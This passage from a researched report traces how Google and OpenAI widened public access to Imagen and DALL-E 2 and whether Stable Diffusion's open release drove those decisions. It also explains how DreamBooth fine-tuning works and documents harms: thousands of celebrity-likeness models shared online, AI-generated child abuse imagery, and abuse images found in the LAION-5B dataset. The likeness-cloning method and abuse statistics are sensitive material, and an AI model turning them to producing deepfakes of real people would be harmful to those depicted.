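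Twenty requests are too few to establish a precise failure rate, but the results show a gap in the newer rules. A picture of a candidate at a party need not show interference with voting, so the cartoon rule may not apply. DALL-E 3's ban on public figures would have covered any candidate prominent enough to count as a public figure, whatever the scene. OpenAI told NewsGuard that it prohibits using its tools to interfere in elections and acts against users who try.

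## What did Google do after August 2022?

When OpenAI dropped its waitlist on 28 September 2022, Google still had no image generator the public could use. It announced two narrow demonstrations in November and gave selected companies access to Imagen in 2023, but did not open it to users in most countries until February 2024. By then Google was also responding to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, so the change cannot be credited to Stable Diffusion alone.

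### DreamBooth

Google withheld its models but kept publishing its methods. DreamBooth came out in August 2022, the same month as Stable Diffusion's weights. Researchers at Google and Boston University developed it to teach a text-to-image model about a specific subject, such as a user's own dog.

DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on typically three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. Every photograph gets the same caption, a rare word followed by an ordinary noun, so the model learns to connect the rare word with that dog. The user can then put the word in a prompt to get pictures of the same dog on a beach or in an oil painting.

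After training on so few pictures, a model may start to draw every dog as the user's dog. To prevent this, the software first has the unaltered model draw a batch of ordinary dogs, then mixes those pictures into the training. It adjusts the weights to reduce

(error on the photographs) + *λ* · (error on the ordinary dogs)

where a larger *λ* preserves more of what the model already knew.

The researchers demonstrated DreamBooth on Imagen, whose weights Google kept private, but within weeks outside programmers had a version running on Stable Diffusion. The method works on people as well as dogs, so Google had helped make another developer's open model better at producing likenesses of real people, although its Parti team had cited deepfakes as a reason for caution.

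### City Dreamer and Wobble

On 2 November 2022, ten weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, Google said the public would "soon" be able to try its image technology in AI Test Kitchen, an app for testing experimental AI and sending Google comments. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, made the announcement in *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide* (2022). The app was available in English in Australia, Canada, Kenya, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022).

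Google planned two demonstrations of Imagen. In City Dreamer, users would choose a theme, such as pumpkins or denim, and Imagen would draw matching buildings, all from the raised angle used in city-building video games. In Wobble, users would design a monster out of clay, felt, marzipan or rubber, dress it and make it dance. The Verge's *Google's text-to-image AI model Imagen is getting its first (very limited) public outing* (2022) reported that users could not request anything else. This restriction ruled out nearly everything Google had worried about, including realistic pictures of people.

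Josh Woodward, a senior director of product management at Google, told The Verge that the AI Test Kitchen app was meant to gather feedback and show how people would break the systems. The app already offered LaMDA, Google's text model, and users had found a weakness by asking it to describe real places. Woodward said that if someone entered Tulsa, Oklahoma, the model might not mention the racial violence there in the 1920s.

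This plan was closer to the outside auditing that Google's researchers had promised to explore than the picker on Imagen's website was. It would still have been of little use as a test, because people who can request only toy cities and monsters cannot find out how Imagen responds to a prompt for a politician or a nude.

The demonstrations probably did not open in the following six months. Creative Bloq reported that Google had just released them, but it seems to have mistaken the announcement for a release. Dean and 9to5Google both described them as coming soon. When Google added a music generator to the app in May 2023, Li (2023) wrote in *Google's AI Test Kitchen adds 'MusicLM' text-to-music creator* that the image demonstrations had "yet to launch" and that the company's plans had probably changed.

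### The alarm over ChatGPT

Judging by its announcements, Google did not open an image generator to anyone outside the company in the 100 days between Stable Diffusion's public release and ChatGPT's. At its November event, Google still presented its slower approach as responsible, and VentureBeat contrasted it with the approaches of OpenAI and Stability AI.

Google's management reacted much more strongly to ChatGPT. In December, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had disrupted the work of numerous groups to respond to the threat, according to a memo and an audio recording that the newspaper obtained. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. It also told employees to build products that could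 create images, as DALL-E did.

ChatGPT threatened Google's main business in a way that image generators did not. Digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue the year before, much of it from search. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to visit a page of links and click on the advertisements. Few people used Google Search to get new pictures, so Stable Diffusion was unlikely to draw them away from it.

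In public, executives continued to defend caution. On 5 December, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). Soon afterwards, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google was losing its competitive edge. According to CNBC, Dean replied that Google was moving "more conservatively" because giving people wrong information posed much more "reputational risk" to Google than to a small start-up.

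Dean was talking about chatbots, so his answer is only indirect evidence about Imagen. Still, it supports the suspicion that Google held back partly to protect its reputation. A fake photograph from a Google product could damage that reputation just as a chatbot's false answer could.

At the same meeting where Google's leaders explained their caution to staff, Pichai also called 2023 a "point of inflection" and said the company could "ship new stuff", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* (2022).

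Those preparations included image products. Khaleej Times' *Google calls in the big guns* describes a meeting, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, of Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Dean and the chief legal officer, Kent Walker. The council reviewed plans for Image Generation Studio, a product for creating and editing pictures that Google expected to present in May, and for a third version of AI Test Kitchen. Google was also working on a tool for making YouTube backgrounds and another for phone wallpaper.

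Google could hardly have started all of these projects in under two weeks. It had also promised City Dreamer and Wobble four weeks before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT may have led Google to give image products higher priority and more staff, but Google had already begun planning a limited release.

### Companies before the public

On 10 May 2023, *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O* (Yang, 2023) announced that Imagen was available on Vertex AI, the service through which Google rents AI models to businesses, but only to members of Google's "trusted tester" programme. They could generate pictures, upload photographs of their own products and edit them with written instructions.

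On the same day, Google opened PaLM 2, its new language model, to everyone with a Google Cloud account. Some of the delay was therefore specific to images, since Google could have opened both models on the same terms if it had abandoned its caution after ChatGPT.

In July Google declared Imagen "generally available", but customers still needed approval through a sales representative to generate or edit pictures, according to *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI* (Barkley, 2023). Google opened two other Imagen features, which describe existing pictures and answer questions about them, to all its cloud customers. It was evidently less worried about these features than about ones that could be used to fake photographs.

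Requiring a sales representative's approval limited access strongly, because Google knew who each customer was. Omnicom, an advertising group, planned to give Imagen to more than 17,000 trained users, and Google's shopping division was testing it with merchants who needed product pictures. Few of these users had a reason to make intimate images of strangers.

Yang mentioned built-in content moderation, and Barkley listed filters for bias, toxicity and other harmful content, but neither explained which prompts the system would refuse. Approved customers therefore had to find out by trying prompts, much as DALL-E 2's early users did.

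### Search, Bard and ImageFX

Google brought image generation to Search, its main consumer product, on 12 October 2023. Users could type "draw a picture of a capybara wearing a chef's hat and cooking breakfast" and get up to four pictures, then edit the description. Google restricted the feature to adults in the United States who searched in English and had joined an experiment called the Search Generative Experience (Budaraju, 2023, *New ways to get inspired with generative AI in Search*). On 25 October, 9to5Google (2023) reported that American members of the experiment were now seeing the feature.

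Google blocked pictures that broke its policy on generative AI, including harmful or misleading ones. It also marked every picture as AI-generated in the file's metadata and with an embedded watermark. Trusted testers had to represent a business, but other people could now join without one, so this was the first real opening to individuals. Google still described it as an experiment, and could watch how one country used it before going further.

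Google introduced an improved model, Imagen 2, in December 2023, but still offered it only to approved business customers of Vertex AI, according to AI News (2023). Seven weeks later, Google put the same model into products for the general public.

That release came on 1 February 2024, as SiliconANGLE's *Google powers up Bard with Gemini Pro and releases new AI tools* (2024) confirms. Google added image generation to Bard, its ChatGPT rival, and renamed the chatbot Gemini later that month. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* says the feature was available in English in most countries. Google also launched ImageFX, a separate tool for making pictures from free-form prompts, in AI Test Kitchen, where fifteen months earlier it had planned to let people design cities and monsters.

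Google tried to prevent violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures, and it filtered out requests for named people. The name filter was broader on its face than OpenAI's ban on public figures, because it also covered private people. ImageFX also had no brush for changing selected parts of a picture at first, but Google added one later when users asked for it.

### Why Google stopped holding back

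Several of the safeguards in the February release match what Google's researchers had called for in 2022. The Parti team had planned to filter prompts and pictures, and had suggested an invisible watermark. Google put one, called SynthID, into the pixels of every Imagen 2 picture from its consumer products. The Imagen team had been troubled by its model's weak pictures of people, and Google said Imagen 2 was better at hands and faces.

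So Google may have released Imagen partly because it had finished some of the work it said it needed to do. There is less evidence that it had finished the work on training data and bias. Google wrote that it had "invested in the safety of training data from the outset", but its announcement did not describe the data or include any measurement of bias. Google had also never set a test that a model had to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether Imagen 2 met the 2022 standard or Google had lowered it.

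Competition probably determined the timing more than the safeguards did. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* credits both ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion with starting the new era that Google had to respond to. The internal record points mainly to ChatGPT. Grant and Metz described Google reorganising within weeks of the chatbot's release, and they named DALL-E as the image product its staff were meant to emulate. The reporting describes no similar upheaval in the 100 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

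Stable Diffusion may still have influenced Google indirectly. Google promised City Dreamer and Wobble ten weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, perhaps because it looked slow beside its competitors. But DALL-E 2 was already open to everyone by then, so even this small step had more than one likely cause.

The delay depends on what counts as access:

| Kind of access | Date | Time since 22 August 2022 |
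|---|---|---|
| Promise of two narrow demonstrations | 2 November 2022 | 10 weeks |
| Imagen for trusted business testers | 10 May 2023 | 8½ months |
| Imagen for approved cloud customers | 18 July 2023 | Nearly 11 months |
| Pictures in Search for American adults who joined the experiment | 12 October 2023 | Nearly 14 months |
| Pictures in Bard for users in most countries | 1 February 2024 | Just over 17 months |

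Google widened access to Imagen in stages, none of which gave outsiders the model's weights. It did not open Imagen to the general public until 528 days after the release of Stable Diffusion, a free competitor, and 14 months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI, by contrast, removed its waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

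## Did Stable Diffusion cause the change?

OpenAI removed its waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion became a free download, but it had been letting more people in since May and gave other reasons for doing so. Stable Diffusion could have caused the change in either of two senses. It might have made OpenAI lift a limit that it would otherwise have kept for years, or it might only have brought forward a step that OpenAI was going to take anyway. The second is a weaker claim, so it needs less evidence.

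### Four explanations

Stable Diffusion was not the only possible influence. OpenAI may have been reacting to earlier rivals, above all Midjourney. It may have been carrying out a staged plan that began with its first testers. Or it may have needed revenue, and let people in as fast as its servers and budget allowed. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

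| Main cause | What OpenAI should then have done |
|---|---|
| Pressure from Stable Diffusion | Changed little before August 2022, then moved quickly, especially on things Stable Diffusion allowed and DALL-E 2 did not, such as pictures of celebrities |
| Pressure from earlier rivals | Let in many more people around July, when Midjourney opened, but kept its filters, since Midjourney had filters too |
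| A staged plan | Admitted people in growing numbers from the spring, adding safeguards at each step |
| Revenue and server capacity | Started charging as it widened access, and first lifted the limits that got in the way of paying customers |

The staged plan is the hardest of these to test because OpenAI never published a schedule, and almost any expansion of access would fit a plan with no dates or final stage. Jang's update in May did not say when the waitlist would end. On 20 July, when OpenAI announced its million invitations, a report carried by LAist, a Los Angeles public radio site, said it was still unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully available to the public.

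### The order of events

| Change | Days from Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 new users a week | 96 before |
| Sharing of realistic invented faces | 62 before |
| One million invitations, paid credits and commercial use | 33 before |
| Uploads of real faces | 28 after |
| End of the waitlist | 37 after |
| API open to all customers | 73 after |

Three of the six changes came before the release, so Stable Diffusion could have influenced them only if OpenAI had acted in anticipation. It may have done so, since the research behind Stable Diffusion had been public since December 2021, but Stability AI did not open its test service until early August. When Michigan Public (2022) covered the million invitations, it named Google, Amazon and Facebook as OpenAI's competitors in AI. A journalist chose those names, not OpenAI, but the list suggests that few people outside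 the field were watching Stability AI in July.

Midjourney fits the July change better, since it opened its public beta eight days before OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI must have prepared most of the change earlier, because eight days is very little time to set up a payment system, write new terms for commercial use and test a new method for making pictures of people more varied. Midjourney may have influenced the date, and OpenAI could have expected the beta, but the announcement was not a hurried response to it. OpenAI then kept its waitlist for another ten weeks while anyone could use Midjourney, so an open competitor with good pictures was not enough to end the waitlist at once.

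The three later changes are where Stable Diffusion might have mattered, and the order of events cannot show whether it did. OpenAI had to end the waitlist on some date, if it was going to end it at all, and that date could easily have fallen soon after a competitor's release by chance. Suppose OpenAI had been certain to open DALL-E 2 within six months of the July announcement, with each of the 184 days equally likely. The chance of an opening in the 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release would then have been

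37 / 184 ≈ 20%

A coincidence with a one-in-five chance is unremarkable. The six-month period is arbitrary, and a longer one would make the coincidence less likely. But the calculation shows why a short gap between two events is weak evidence that the first caused the second when the second was already going to happen.

OpenAI says it improved its filters that summer, when Midjourney was open to the public and OpenAI was negotiating a large investment from Microsoft. Any of these could have led to the same decision in the same month.

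OpenAI's user total grew by roughly 125,000 people a week in September, and by about 290,000 a week in the five weeks after the waitlist ended. The counts are not strictly comparable, and the publicity must have attracted some of the new users. Even so, the waitlist was probably still keeping many people out when OpenAI ended it.

Google, a rough comparison for OpenAI, faced the same free competitor but did not open Imagen to the public that autumn. Stable Diffusion was therefore not enough by itself to make a developer open its model. It may have mattered more to OpenAI, which already had a running service with set prices and more than a million users.

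### What OpenAI said in public

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for each major step. According to VentureBeat, the company wrote in September that scaling DALL-E responsibly, while learning how people used and misused it, "has required an iterative deployment approach".

Improved safeguards are a more convincing explanation for OpenAI's earlier steps than for its later ones. In June OpenAI allowed people to share realistic faces on the same day that it blocked uploads of real ones, so users could see what had changed and why it might reduce the risk. In July it listed its measures against deception, harmful pictures and bias. In September it said its filters had improved but gave no measurements to support the claim. Its safety systems may well have improved, but outsiders could not tell whether they had improved enough to justify opening the service that month, or whether OpenAI would have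 accepted the same filters without a competitor.

OpenAI's silence about Stable Diffusion is weak evidence either way, because a company that had just dropped a safeguard in response to a competitor would have good reason to talk about its filters instead. Brundage had been more frank in the spring, when he acknowledged that rivals were catching up. OpenAI was therefore already thinking about competition at least four months before Stable Diffusion's release, which suggests it was responding to a general race more than to one rival.

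When VentureBeat reported the end of the waitlist, it mentioned that start-ups were offering more accessible image generators, naming Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. It also noted that Daniel Jeffries, Stability AI's new chief information officer, had published a post that same day about "putting the open back in AI", an obvious dig at OpenAI's name. Journalists could see that the companies were competing over openness, but VentureBeat did not quote anyone at OpenAI who linked the decision to either rival.

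### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

Better evidence about motives comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. The journalist Alex Heath published extracts, including text messages from 2022 about Stability AI, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026).

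In one of them, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI was missing the chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible, partly to keep the company's lead and reduce competition.

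Murati, a senior executive, also objected to letting Stability AI set OpenAI's timetable. She wrote that doing everything to get a model out within a couple of weeks, because OpenAI had heard that Stability AI was about to open-source a similar one, would be "not in line at all with my motivations". Her objection suggests that someone had proposed this or that she feared it would happen.

Heath does not give the month of these messages, but an email quoted by Willison (2026) is dated 1 October 2022, three days after the waitlist ended. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects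 to raise money.

By the beginning of October, OpenAI's leaders saw Stability AI as a serious competitor and were willing to discuss releasing a model because of it. But Altman's email is about a language model, and the text messages are about open-source releases. DALL-E 2's waitlist and its rules on faces don't come up in either.

It is a matter of judgement how far these documents apply to DALL-E 2. Publishing a language model's weights is a much bigger step than letting more people use a hosted service, because the developer cannot take the weights back. If Altman was prepared to publish weights to get ahead of Stability AI, then Stable Diffusion probably played some part in the smaller, more reversible decision about DALL-E 2 a few days earlier.

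On the other hand, Altman hoped to discourage a release that had not happened yet by acting first. With images, OpenAI was too late for that, since people already had Stable Diffusion's weights on their computers. Opening DALL-E 2 could still win users and developers. An executive might also have treated the two decisions separately, one as long-term strategy and the other as the next step for an existing product.

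The messages also show that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about several rivals, of which Stability AI was only one. In October 2022 they were arguing about Reid Hoffman, an early investor who had started a rival laboratory called Inflection. Altman told colleagues that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. OpenAI was competing with these rivals for money as well as for users.

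Lawyers and journalists looking for conflict selected these extracts from a much larger record. A message proposing to end the waitlist because of Stable Diffusion would nearly settle the question, as would a schedule from July that set the opening for the end of September.

### Revenue and servers

Microsoft gave OpenAI another reason to widen access. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to get a further $10 billion investment. OpenAI enlarged the team that brought its products to market and began negotiating the investment in the summer of 2022. The filing is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but its claim about money is specific, and the dates match the introduction of paid credits in July.

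Microsoft also worried about costs. A report on the trial, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, quotes a 2022 email in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained that the company "will lose 4 bil next year!!!" on the partnership. He saw no sense in spending so much without control.

DALL-E 2's website could not have solved this problem. In late September, users were making a little over 2 million pictures a day. If they had paid for every one at OpenAI's price of about 3.3 cents, a year's income would have been

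2,000,000 × $0.0326 × 365 ≈ $24 million

or about a quarter of Microsoft's target. The true figure must have been far lower, because the monthly free credits were enough for 60 pictures. The average user was making about 40 a month and so did not need to pay at all. Only the heavier users brought in money.

Ending the waitlist therefore added many people who would use OpenAI's computing time without paying and a smaller number who would pay. This makes more sense as a way to find customers and show investors that demand was growing than as a quick way to raise revenue.

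OpenAI was also impressing Microsoft with GPT-4, a language model it had not yet announced. Heath quotes a draft chapter of an unpublished book by Nadella, which describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, two days after Stable Diffusion's release, where Altman was to demonstrate the model. Microsoft's investment seems to have depended much more on language models than on image models.

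Money explains OpenAI's release of the API better than Stable Diffusion does. Businesses pay for every picture their customers make, and the largest potential customer was Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft planned to put DALL-E 2 into a new website, Bing Image Creator, and into its Designer app, so that people could use the pictures in presentations, posters and social media posts. A long waitlist on OpenAI's site would have looked strange once a search engine offered the same model. Microsoft's plans may have encouraged OpenAI to end the waitlist, although the published messages don't confirm this.

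The desire for revenue would also explain some of the limits OpenAI kept. A toy company or a maker of office software has little use for pornography or fake pictures of politicians, and might leave a supplier known for them. We would expect a company that wanted business customers to allow commercial use and family photographs but ban sex, violence and politics, as OpenAI did. But a cautious company following a staged plan might well make the same choices, so they don't show which explanation is right.

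The role of server capacity is harder to assess. A shortage of processors could explain why OpenAI admitted people slowly at first, and paid credits could have helped it afford more. OpenAI clearly found much more computing power as daily output grew between the spring and late September. But it did not mention capacity as a reason in July or September, and without figures for its spare servers, there is no way to tell whether capacity ever determined the date of a change.

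### What a picture cost

If price competition had forced OpenAI to act, the first sign would probably be in DALL-E 2's price. A picture made from a prompt cost about 3.3 cents. Edits and variations cost about 4.3 cents per picture because each credit produced fewer of them.

Stability AI also charged for DreamStudio, its hosted service. Weights & Biases' *DreamStudio & Stability AI API See Price Drop Following Stable Diffusion v2.0* reported that a picture with the default settings originally cost one credit. A later price list on MIT Docubase, a university database of tools for documentary makers, gives $10 for 1,000 credits, or 1 cent each. PetaPixel's report from the launch in August gave about $12 for roughly 1,000 prompts, or 1.2 cents each. DALL-E 2 was therefore about three times as expensive per picture:

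| Service | Price per picture, autumn 2022 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, from a prompt | 3.3 cents |
| DALL-E 2, edit or variation | 4.3 cents |
| DreamStudio, default settings | 1 to 1.2 cents |
| Stable Diffusion on the user's own computer | No charge beyond the computer and electricity |

A DALL-E 2 prompt cost about 13 cents and returned four pictures. Claims that DALL-E 2 cost at least ten times as much as DreamStudio in this period are wrong because they rest on comparing the price of a whole prompt with that of a single DreamStudio picture, which exaggerates the gap fourfold.

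The gap became that wide later. After releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI cut the price of a default picture on DreamStudio by 80%, to 0.2 credits, as Weights & Biases reported on 2 December. At 1 cent a credit, a picture then cost 0.2 cents, about a sixteenth of DALL-E 2's July price. But OpenAI had made all of its 2022 changes by then, so the cut could not have caused them.

A thousand pictures cost about $33 from OpenAI and $10 to $12 from DreamStudio. That threefold difference mattered to someone making thousands of pictures, but not to the average user, whose pictures fell within OpenAI's free allowance.

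The history of OpenAI's free credits also counts against the theory that it was competing on price. OpenAI later limited them to people who had signed up before 6 April 2023, so new users got a worse deal even though Stable Diffusion was still available for free. OpenAI could never have matched the price of a model that people ran at home for free. It could compete by being easier to use, since its service needed no installation or powerful computer. But the waitlist kept people from using the service, and in that respect it was a bigger handicap than the price.

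### The effect on each restriction

Stable Diffusion almost certainly did not cause OpenAI's decision in June to let people share realistic invented faces. OpenAI made that change two months before Stable Diffusion's release and tied it to new blocks on uploads and public figures, so the staged plan explains it best.

Stable Diffusion is also very unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's million invitations in July, which came before its release. OpenAI had probably been planning to expand access for some time and wanted to start earning money from the model. Midjourney may have influenced the exact date, but that is little more than a guess based on the eight days between its open beta and the invitations.

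OpenAI's decision to allow uploads of real faces is the most uncertain case. Stable Diffusion let people alter any photograph on their own computers, so OpenAI's ban prevented less harm after August and annoyed users who now had an alternative. But the ban was only three months old, users had complained about losing a feature they liked, and OpenAI said its filters had improved. Stable Diffusion may have been the deciding factor, but it is about equally plausible that OpenAI would have made the change in September without it.

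Stable Diffusion is more likely to have affected the end of the DALL-E 2 waitlist than any other change. OpenAI had not promised to open DALL-E 2 to everyone, and the waitlist was still keeping people out. Once anyone could download a comparable model, the waitlist protected the public much less and lost OpenAI potential users. OpenAI's leaders were also worried about Stability AI around that time. Stable Diffusion probably brought the opening forward, perhaps by weeks or a few months, although Midjourney and Microsoft's plans may have contributed. Confidence in this conclusion is only moderate. It is much less likely that OpenAI would have kept the waitlist for years without Stable Diffusion, because it had already let in more than a million people and was looking for customers.

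For the API, the commercial explanation is stronger. OpenAI was already testing the API with several customers when it ended the DALL-E 2 waitlist, and companies had begun building products on it. Stable Diffusion may have added some urgency, since its licence let businesses use the model without paying OpenAI, and Murati was worried about losing developers. But OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 in the same way before Stable Diffusion existed, and would very probably have done the same with DALL-E 2 anyway.

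Stable Diffusion did not make OpenAI drop its bans on public figures, sexual pictures or political content in 2022. People had used Stable Diffusion to make celebrity deepfakes even before its public release, so if OpenAI had been trying to match everything its rival allowed, it would probably have relaxed the ban on public figures first. Instead, it strengthened that ban and kept it until March 2025. Any pressure Stable Diffusion put on OpenAI in 2022 affected who could use DALL-E 2 far more than what they could make with it.

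## What harm followed the open release, and could restraint have prevented it?

Nobody knows how many harmful pictures people have made with Stable Diffusion, because the program runs on private computers and leaves no central record. Researchers can only count the models people share for depicting a particular person, the abuse images that reach the web, and the illegal pictures in the training data. Very little of this evidence shows which harm came from Stable Diffusion rather than from other tools.

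### Models made to depict real people

The clearest link to Stable Diffusion comes from a count of downloadable models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned image models, for every variant its creator had tagged "Celebrity". A variant is a fine-tuned copy of a model or, more often, a small add-on file that changes what the model draws. Nearly all the tagged variants were for making realistic pictures of a real person, usually named in the variant's title.

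The Oxford Internet Institute researchers found 34,439 of these variants, which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times since Civitai opened in November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women, mostly actors or musicians. Outside the top 100, one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 variants, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

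Download counts don't measure use, because someone may download a variant and never use it, or make thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures themselves, to avoid adding to the problem, so they could not check how realistic or sexual the results were. They missed every model that people trained and kept private. Civitai's rules forbid sexual pictures of real people, which gave creators a reason to hide what a variant was for, yet 14.5% of the variants still carried the tag "sexy". Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind at the time, but the counts come from public data that others could check.

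The total of 34,439 doesn't show which models people had fine-tuned, so the researchers took a second sample of 15,349 of the more widely used variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. The sample covered variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers labelled each variant using its name and description.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
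|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants for depicting real people | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Time on Civitai by the end of 2024 | About two years | About five months |

Flux variants that depict real people received almost as many downloads in five months as the equivalent Stable Diffusion variants had in two years. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in the month of Flux's release and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. Stable Diffusion therefore probably accounts for most celebrity variants uploaded before August 2024 and a shrinking share of those uploaded since.

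### AI-generated images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, warned in *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) that even trained analysts would struggle to tell the most convincing AI-generated abuse images from photographs. Its analysts had spent a month studying one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach.

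The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content* says investigators found 20,254 AI-generated images in the material they examined and judged 11,108 of them potentially criminal. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing those 11,108. *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) reports that 2,978 broke British law and that 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real abuse images.

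A forum used by abusers doesn't show how common such images were elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists only 51 web addresses where the charity found such images in its ordinary work in 2023. A year later, the images were easier to come across. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *More people exposed to AI child sexual abuse images and videos* (2024), almost all the AI material in the charity's recent reports was on the open web, and members of the public made 78% of the reports.

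The later counts are higher, but they use different units. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 193 reports containing realistic AI material in 2024 and 491 in 2025, and one report may contain many pictures. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. In October 2026, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reported 6,310 still images for the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

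Video explains the 14% rise. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) counts 3,440 AI videos in 2025, a rise of 26,362%, which implies about 13 in 2024. Subtracting the videos from each year's total leaves the still images:

2024: 8,029 / 1.14 − 13 ≈ 7,030

2025: 8,029 − 3,440 = 4,589

If the Internet Watch Foundation counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose steeply in 2026. These swings may partly reflect where analysts looked. AI material also remained a small part of the charity's work. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, and the 491 involving AI material were 0.16% of them.

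The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports to a British helpline in the first half of 2026 in which a child believed someone had faked a picture of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figure includes every kind of digital editing.

None of these counts shows which program made a picture. Stable Diffusion probably produced much of the material in 2023, when the main hosted services blocked sexual prompts and there were few other good open models. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes Stanford University researchers who called an older version "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". By 2026 people had many more tools, and Stable Diffusion's share cannot be estimated from these figures. It makes still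 images, so it cannot by itself explain the growth in video.

### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

The Stanford researchers had been examining LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they mainly used software that converts each picture into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. This let them search without viewing the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that the search found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside experts had validated 1,008.

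LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. In a statement, it stressed that the dataset contains links to pictures on the public web, not the pictures themselves, and that it had filtered out illegal content before the release. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the finding from the press, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months, and that this had delayed its response.

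LAION published a cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024. It compared the original with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with Stanford's list. It then removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the true number may be higher, because hashes can only identify abuse images that the organisations had already recorded.

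LAION also removed links to ordinary photographs of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, and warned that a model trained on photos of real children can produce convincing fakes of any child.

It is hard to tell how much the illegal images affected Stable Diffusion. The 1,008 validated links were about one in every 5.8 million entries. LAION found 1,714 matches with Stanford's list, 788 of them in the English-language part, where Stable Diffusion's training began. Stanford's researchers thought the images had probably made models better at producing abuse material. Mostaque's reason for filtering version 2.0 was that a model can combine what it learns from adult and innocent pictures. That would apply even without the illegal images, so the much larger amount of adult material may have mattered more. The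 children in the photographs were harmed whether or not the images affected the model.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. O'Brien and Hadero report that Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre said of the older version of Stable Diffusion, "We can't take that back." Stability AI said it had not released that version. This matches version 1.5, which Runway published. *Exposing the rotten reality of AI training data* (Hendrix, 2023) lists version 1.5 among the models trained on the dataset.

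Google withheld Imagen partly because of the content of the older LAION-400M dataset, and the discovery supports that reason. LAION withdrew both that dataset and the larger LAION-5B, although Stanford's count covers only LAION-5B.

### What people gained from the weights

Stanford could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it. OpenAI said it does not use LAION's data, but outsiders cannot run the same search on the private datasets used to train its models.

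Access to the weights allows other kinds of research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains that researchers with the weights can study how a model works internally and test it without the safety filters that would block some experiments. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models.

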